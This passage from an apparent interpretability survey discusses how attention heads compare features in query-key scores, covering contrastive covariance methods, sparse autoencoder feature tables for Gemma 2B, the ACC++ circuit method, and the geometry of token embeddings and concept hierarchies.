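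The discordance heads' QK matrices tend to have negative eigenvalues, while the other heads' tend to have positive ones. O'Desky's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the symmetric part of the matrix. The pattern fits Li's finding that eigenvalues of the full QK matrix track how strongly tokens match themselves, but it doesn't show which properties a head compares.

It is unclear whether the place head works like the discordance heads. Running the 185 sentences through the discordance heads and the banana questions through the place head would show whether either responds to the other's kind of mismatch.

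Head 9 of GPT-2 small's first layer also resembles the place head. Going by the examples in *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, both heads would attend more to a foreign place than to a local one, but this similarity isn't enough to show that they share a mechanism.

Head 9 can only use information about Canada that is already in the embedding of "Winnipeg", while the Haiku head can use information that earlier heads have copied from other tokens, which is how it came to treat the word "a" as Zambian.

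We also know more about how the Haiku head scores these pairs. Its preference remained after Luger and colleagues removed the average query and key, whereas the curve for head 9's preference includes any tendency to attend to certain keys whatever the query. But the Haiku evidence doesn't show whether the head penalises repeats of a token, as head 9 does.

Repeating the country and city measurement on GPT-2's head 9 would make the comparison fairer. This would mean computing queries for countries and keys for cities from GPT-2's embeddings, subtracting the averages, and checking whether countries also score negatively with their own cities. A positive or near-zero score would be evidence against a shared mechanism. A negative score would show that both heads give lower scores to a country paired with its own cities, but they could do so through different features. In GPT-2, for instance,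 the lower score might come from any property that place names in the same country tend to share, such as their language of origin.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which can help researchers find heads with similar attention patterns in other models. But Luger and colleagues' released code can split attention scores into pairs of features only for models that have a trained feature dictionary. Without one, a researcher could see that "Ivory" attends to "a" but would have no direct way to find the Zambian feature behind it.

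## Separating the features inside query-key scores

Tracing attention in Claude Haiku 3.5 from "Ivory" to a Zambian feature required a dictionary of 10 million features that Anthropic had already trained. The hand study of GPT-2's first layer had no such dictionary. Its token score tables give one number for each pair of tokens and don't divide the embeddings into parts such as country, word class or spelling. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for such parts without a dictionary. The researcher names a property, such as being a fruit, and the method works out which directions in a head's queries and keys carry it.

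### Comparing pairs that match with pairs that don't

The method needs many pairs of a query and a key that share the property, and many that don't but are otherwise the same. With q and k written as rows, qᵀk is a table of the products of every query entry with every key entry. Lee and colleagues average this table over each set of pairs and subtract:

ΔC = (average of qᵀk over matching pairs) − (average of qᵀk over non-matching pairs)

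They call ΔC the contrastive covariance, though they don't subtract the average query and key as one would for an ordinary covariance.

A made-up head shows what the subtraction does. Suppose every token has two properties, a and b, each of which is 1 or −1 at random. The query of one token is (a, b), and the key of another, with properties a′ and b′, is (3a′, −2b′). Then qᵀk is:

| | 3a′ | −2b′ |
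|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3aa′ | −2ab′ |
| **b** | 3ba′ | −2bb′ |

The upper left entry is always 3 when the tokens share property a and always −3 when they differ in it. The other entries average zero in both cases. ΔC therefore has a 6 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, so it isolates the entry that carries a.

The diagonal of qᵀk sums to the attention score, so the diagonal of ΔC sums to how much a match raises the average score. For a, the sum is 6. For b, it is −4, because this head lowers the score when tokens share b. If the place head in Claude Haiku 3.5 suppresses pairs from the same country, its sum for "same country" should also be negative.

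In a real head, a property can lie along several directions that don't line up with single entries. Singular value decomposition finds these directions in pairs, one for queries and one for keys. Lee and colleagues define a feature's rank as the number of pairs needed to account for 99 per cent of the sum of squared entries in ΔC. The diagonal shows whether a match raises or lowers the score, which singular values can't show because they are never negative.

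### A task with known features

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on a task whose features they had built. The head receives 16 items, each with a label and two codes. Each code is a short row of 1s and −1s. The head also receives a selector, which contains both codes of one item but not its label. It must find that item and output its label. Different random matrices write the codes into the items and into the selector, so the head can't find the item just by comparing how similar the vectors are.

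Call the first code z and the matrices that write it into items and selector A and B. The second code is the same in the matching and the non-matching key, so it cancels, which leaves

ΔC = W_Qᵀ Bᵀ (average of zᵀz − average of zᵀz′) A W_K

where z′ is a code that differs from z. If z has r entries, the bracket has rank r, and so does ΔC if the head has enough dimensions. The derivation ignores noise and assumes that the keys contain no information about the label.

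The trained heads had queries of 8 or 16 entries. The method recovered the correct rank of both codes as long as the codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. In one head with a three-entry code, the keys and queries clustered at the eight corners of a cube when projected onto the recovered directions. Each possible value of the code had its own corner, and matching keys and queries shared a corner.

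Lee and colleagues confirmed with an intervention that the heads use these directions. They swapped the parts of the correct item's key and another item's key that lay in the recovered directions. Swapping both codes moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping the same number of random directions moved much less.

The method failed when the two codes needed more dimensions than the head had. The head then compressed both codes into shared directions, which is called superposition, and the method recovered the wrong ranks. A GPT-2 head has 64 dimensions for everything it compares, so its features may overlap in the same way.

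A subtler problem appeared even in heads with spare capacity. In a version of the task where the codes consist of continuous numbers, the heads compared each number in a code separately, but Lee and colleagues had defined the whole code as one feature, and the method returned it as one. They acknowledge that a feature a person defines may not be a unit the model uses.

### Fruits and boxes in Llama

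Lee and colleagues first applied the method to a language model by studying heads that attend to the list items in a requested category. They chose the three heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that did this most strongly and wrote 2,000 prompts. They took the query from the last token of each prompt, counted items of the requested category as matches, and computed a separate ΔC for each category. The rank of ΔC was always 1 for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries.

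The design of the experiment nearly guarantees this rank. In the fruit prompts, the requested category is always fruit, so the query should hardly depend on which item supplies the key. The average of qᵀk is then the average query times the average key, and

ΔC ≈ q̄ᵀ (k̄_fruit − k̄_other)

where bars mark averages. A product of one query vector and one key vector always has rank 1. Any head whose average key differs between fruits and other items would give this result, including a head that ignored the difference in its scores.

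The arrangement of queries and keys along the five directions is better evidence. When Lee and colleagues plotted them, each category formed a cluster, and the queries for a category lined up with its keys. Swapping the parts of the keys along these directions moved attention from one item to another, such as from a fruit to an animal, much more effectively than swapping the parts along five random directions. But some attention stayed with the original item, so these heads also compare something outside the five directions.

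The other application used prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", and then ask which box holds one of them. Earlier work had shown that models can find the box by the order in which the objects appear or by the object's identity. For order, the matching key was the box at the same position in the list as the requested object. For identity, Lee and colleagues copied each prompt, changed the object it asked about, and counted the new object's box as the non-match.

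Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time. In these heads, order usually had rank 2 or 3 and identity had rank 9 or 10. By the same reasoning as for fruits, nine places in the list could produce a rank of up to 8, so a rank of 2 or 3 shows that the heads represent order compactly. Exchanging the order directions or the identity directions moved some of the attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. The order directions also worked for requested objects that the researchers hadn't used to find them, which suggests that they represent order. The researchers also ran the interventions for categories and boxes on Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

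Once the directions are known, each score can be split exactly. Lee and colleagues write the query as

q = q_order + q_identity + q_rest

and multiply each part by the key. Any overlap between order and identity counts towards order, because they remove that part first. In their example, identity contributed more than order, though it also has more dimensions, and part of the scores remained unexplained. The example also revealed partial mistakes that the final attention weights hid: the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part another. Because only score differences affect attention, the share of the differences between boxes would be a better measure of what remains unexplained.

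For head 9 of GPT-2's first layer, one could compare "Winnipeg" with Canadian and with foreign cities and check whether the diagonal of ΔC sums to a negative number. But unlike with the codes in the toy task, one can't hold everything else fixed with real words, so ΔC would also include whatever else cities in one country share, such as a language. The researcher also has to think of "same country" first. Lee and colleagues call this a limitation and leave finding features without human guidance to future work.

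### Features learned without labels

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need to name a feature in advance. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains, such a network takes an internal vector x of a language model, converts it into a much longer list of activities z, and rebuilds x from them:

z = f(x W_e + b_e)  and  x ≈ z W_d + b_d

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and each row of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but allows only a few nonzero activities at a time. After training, people or language models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Position* (2025) argues that these networks are best suited to discovering unknown concepts.

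With F as a table of feature directions, F W_QK Fᵀ is a score table for pairs of features, and like a token score table it requires no text. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, makes this possible for Gemma 2 2B. It provides about 16,000 features for the vectors that enter layer 13, so each head in that layer has more than 250 million feature pairs. These are four of the strongest for head 7, with labels written by GPT-4o:

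| Query feature | Key: conditional phrases | Key: technical performance terms |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional phrases | 0.328 | −0.327 |
| Technical performance terms | −0.324 | 0.322 |

The four entries probably reflect one fact about the head, although they appear to show it both favouring positions with the same feature and avoiding positions with the other one. If the two feature directions were exact opposites, f and −f, the four entries would have the same size and exactly these signs. The 24 entries for head 7 that are largest in absolute value form six groups of four like this, so listing them all makes the description of the head look more thorough than it is.

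The OV tables for this layer show how attending to one feature promotes or suppresses features after the layer. They are generally easier to interpret. In head 0, attending to a feature for scientific studies promotes one for past participles and auxiliary verbs, which are common in reports of finished research. Other links make no obvious sense, including the strongest OV link in head 0, which leads from the word "little" to mathematical equations.

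The difference may be partly because an OV link is meaningful on its own, whereas a QK score matters only relative to the scores of other positions in the same text. The QK tables also leave out the rotary position embeddings, and many feature pairs with high scores may seldom occur together. In head 0, which seems to attend mostly to the previous token, no QK entry is larger than about 0.1. Poor labels are a problem for both kinds of table.

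### Following a score back to its sources

A feature table doesn't show where in the model a feature comes from. For the Haiku head, researchers had to find the source of the Zambian feature by hand. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, automate this step with a method called ACC++, which needs neither a named feature nor a trained dictionary. For one case of a head attending to a token, it works as follows:

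1. Write the vector at the looking position as the sum of what the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs have contributed.
2. Split each contribution along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the signals by how much they affect the attention weight after softmax.
4. Remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

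The same procedure applies to the position looked at.

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to 100 sentences like the one about John and Mary, then had a language model describe each signal that caused attention, using the texts in which the signal was strongest. A description passed if a judging model accepted it significantly more often for such texts than for random ones. Descriptions passed for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test separates patterns from noise but doesn't measure how good a description is, so even these figures are generous.

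The signals also varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, changing the order of the two names changed the signals that heads received. Franco and colleagues also compared four languages and found that the models often used the same components but different signals. A head can therefore attend to the right name because of different signals in different sentences, so no single description of its mechanism would cover every case. Like the method of Cho and colleagues, ACC++ relies on perpendicular singular directions.

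Another option is to change the model so that there is less to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued to train existing models with a penalty on every connection between two positions. A switch opens each connection with a probability that depends on the connection's score. In GPT-2, the heads then used 0.22 per cent of their possible connections, while the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. In the larger OLMo-7B, they used 0.44 per cent. Some tasks then required up to four times fewer heads, which makes it easier to find the head responsible for a given step.

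In these models, the absolute value of each score matters. Adding 5 to every score in a row leaves ordinary attention unchanged, but here it would open more switches. However, the additional training can change what a head compares, so an explanation of the sparse GPT-2 may not apply to the original, even though their similar loss means they predict text about equally well.

### What token embeddings contain

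For heads in the first layers, one could also describe the embeddings once and reuse the description for every head. The findings about GPT-2 so far suggest a sum like this for token t:

e_t = shared part + frequency part + category parts + individual part + remainder

Such a model would cover all the heads that read token embeddings, with one term in the score for each pair of parts.

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) measured several of these parts in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. Distances between embeddings came to match human judgements of word similarity within the first 15 per cent of training, and they also reflected parts of speech and verb classes. The match with frequency rank kept growing until the end of training. Pythia's embeddings correlated at 0.56 with judgements of similarity, as between "car"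 and "truck", but only at 0.21 with judgements of relatedness, as between "car" and "road". If the same is true of GPT-2, its context heads must find related words by something other than closeness in the embedding space.

Some of what an embedding contains may have no meaning. Every embedding starts training as a random vector, and Papadimitriou and Prince found that among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of this starting arrangement. For rarer tokens, part of the remainder therefore comes from this random start, and no list of features will explain it.

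Pythia and OLMo store separate vectors for input and output, and the two sets had a fairly low correlation, especially for rare words. Findings about output vectors therefore may not hold for the input embeddings that a first-layer head reads. For example, *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that output vectors encode common tokens mainly in the directions with the largest and smallest singular values. If input embeddings are similar, removing a single direction would not remove all the frequency information.

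Other researchers have split embedding tables into directions without choosing the properties first. *ICA Lens* (2026) did this for the input embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B using independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary as independently of each other as possible. "King" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has components for women and for the letter Q, while "king" has components for the letter K, for word form and for common tokens. A similar mixture in GPT-2 would help explain why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" stays closer to "king" than to "queen".

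*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) approximated the embeddings of several models, including GPT-2, as sums of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary had eight times as many directions as an embedding has dimensions, and the sums reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variance. For "season", the tokens that shared its main directions formed clearer groups than its nearest neighbours did. *Successor Heads* (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on token vectors taken after the first MLP. Those vectors are close to the processed embeddings that L1H5 reads, so a similar dictionary could be a starting point for studying that head.

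Some token embeddings may not be well described as a sum of parts. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether the space around each token is roughly flat and smooth, and found that it not always is. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that tokens often have similar relative orientations in different models, so a description of one model's embeddings could help with another's.

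### Categories and their subdivisions

The preferences of head 9 and L1H5 depend on categories within categories, so it matters how embeddings represent them. The best-known proposal comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, and concerns output vectors. They look for a vector ℓ_animal that makes animal words more likely when added to the model's final internal vector, without changing anything else. Changing "animal" to the more specific "bird" should then leave the general animal part alone, which requires

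ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

They tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, using Gemma and Llama 3. Before measuring angles, they whitened the vectors, subtracting the average and rescaling so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. The dot products were close to zero, as predicted.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* showed that the same result also holds where it shouldn't, for categories of unrelated objects and even for random output vectors from an untrained model. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma 2B, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, and whitening pushes real vectors towards being perpendicular too.

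A small calculation shows why this is enough. Let a, b, c and d be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the first three form an arbitrary category with the vector m = (a + b + c)/3. Then m · a and m · m are both ⅓, so m · (a − m) = 0, and likewise for b and c, so the category passes the test. (The average follows the scaling of Park and colleagues. The critique uses the sum, which would give −2.) For the outsider d, m · (d − m) = −⅓. The test therefore detects whether a token belongs to the group that defined the category vector, but it can't show that the group is meaningful.

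This also explains a result that seems to favour the proposal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found values near zero for real parent concepts in Gemma 2B but clearly different values for parents assigned at random. A real parent's vector comes largely from the same words as its child's, while a random parent's usually doesn't. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested internal vectors for mathematical concepts, derived from texts about each concept, and found nearly the same cosine for true parents (about −0.67) as for random concepts (about −0.70), with neither close to zero.

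Nava and Wyart offer better evidence that embeddings reflect a hierarchy. They observed that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, and proved that under this condition the main directions of simple word vectors separate broad categories before narrow ones. For living things, their measure of co-occurrence for words d steps apart in the WordNet tree is roughly 1.967 e^(−1.235 d). "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, as are "bird" and "fish", while a plant and an animal are four steps apart. In a table of these values for the four words, the direction that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of 2.11, and the directions that separate flower from tree and bird from fish each have an eigenvalue of 1.80, so the broad division comes first.

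They then sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet. The main directions matched the prediction much better than when the words were shuffled, both in simple word vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. This test compares the vectors of single words, so shared members can't produce the result. The result held with and without whitening.

Such directions would fit the behavior of the two GPT-2 heads. If the two entries in the toy head with *cat*, *dog* and *Paris* represented the broad and the narrow division, "bird" would score higher with "fish" than with itself, and lowest with "tree". For head 9, the broad division might be between places and other things, and the narrow ones between countries.

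Most of the evidence on hierarchy comes from output vectors:

| Work | Models | Vectors | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Prince | Pythia 12B, OLMo 7B | Input and output, separate | Similarity, grammar, frequency |
| *ICA Lens* | Qwen 3.5 2B | Input | Meaning, gender, spelling |
| *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* | GPT-2 and others | Embedding table (in GPT-2, also the output table) | A few directions per token |
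| Park and colleagues | Gemma, Llama 3 | Output | Categories and subcategories |
| Nava and Wyart | Gemma 2B | Output | Broad divisions before narrow ones |

Gemma 2B, like GPT-2, uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the results for Gemma 2B also describe the vectors that enter its first layer. For later layers and for names that span several tokens, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses learned linear maps instead. One such map takes the internal vector for "Tokyo" to the one for "Japan".

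### Measuring what is left over

A dictionary that reproduces 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's embeddings could still miss everything that a particular head compares. Each head reads at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. If the embeddings varied equally in all directions, those 64 would contain only about 8 per cent of the variance, all of which could fall within the 10 per cent that the dictionary misses.

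It would be safer to measure the remainder in the scores. One could replace each embedding with its reconstruction from named parts, recompute the token score table, and subtract the average of each row from both tables. With s for the original scores and ŝ for the recomputed ones, the share explained is

1 − Σ (s_ij − ŝ_ij)² / Σ s_ij²

Removing one part at a time would then show which parts a head depends on. For head 9, removing the individual part should raise the scores of repeats, and removing the country part, if there is one, should raise the scores of cities in the same country. If the parts account for only a low share of the scores, the description has left out something the head uses. A high share would not prove that the parts are the ones the model uses, because other sets of features can give the same scores.
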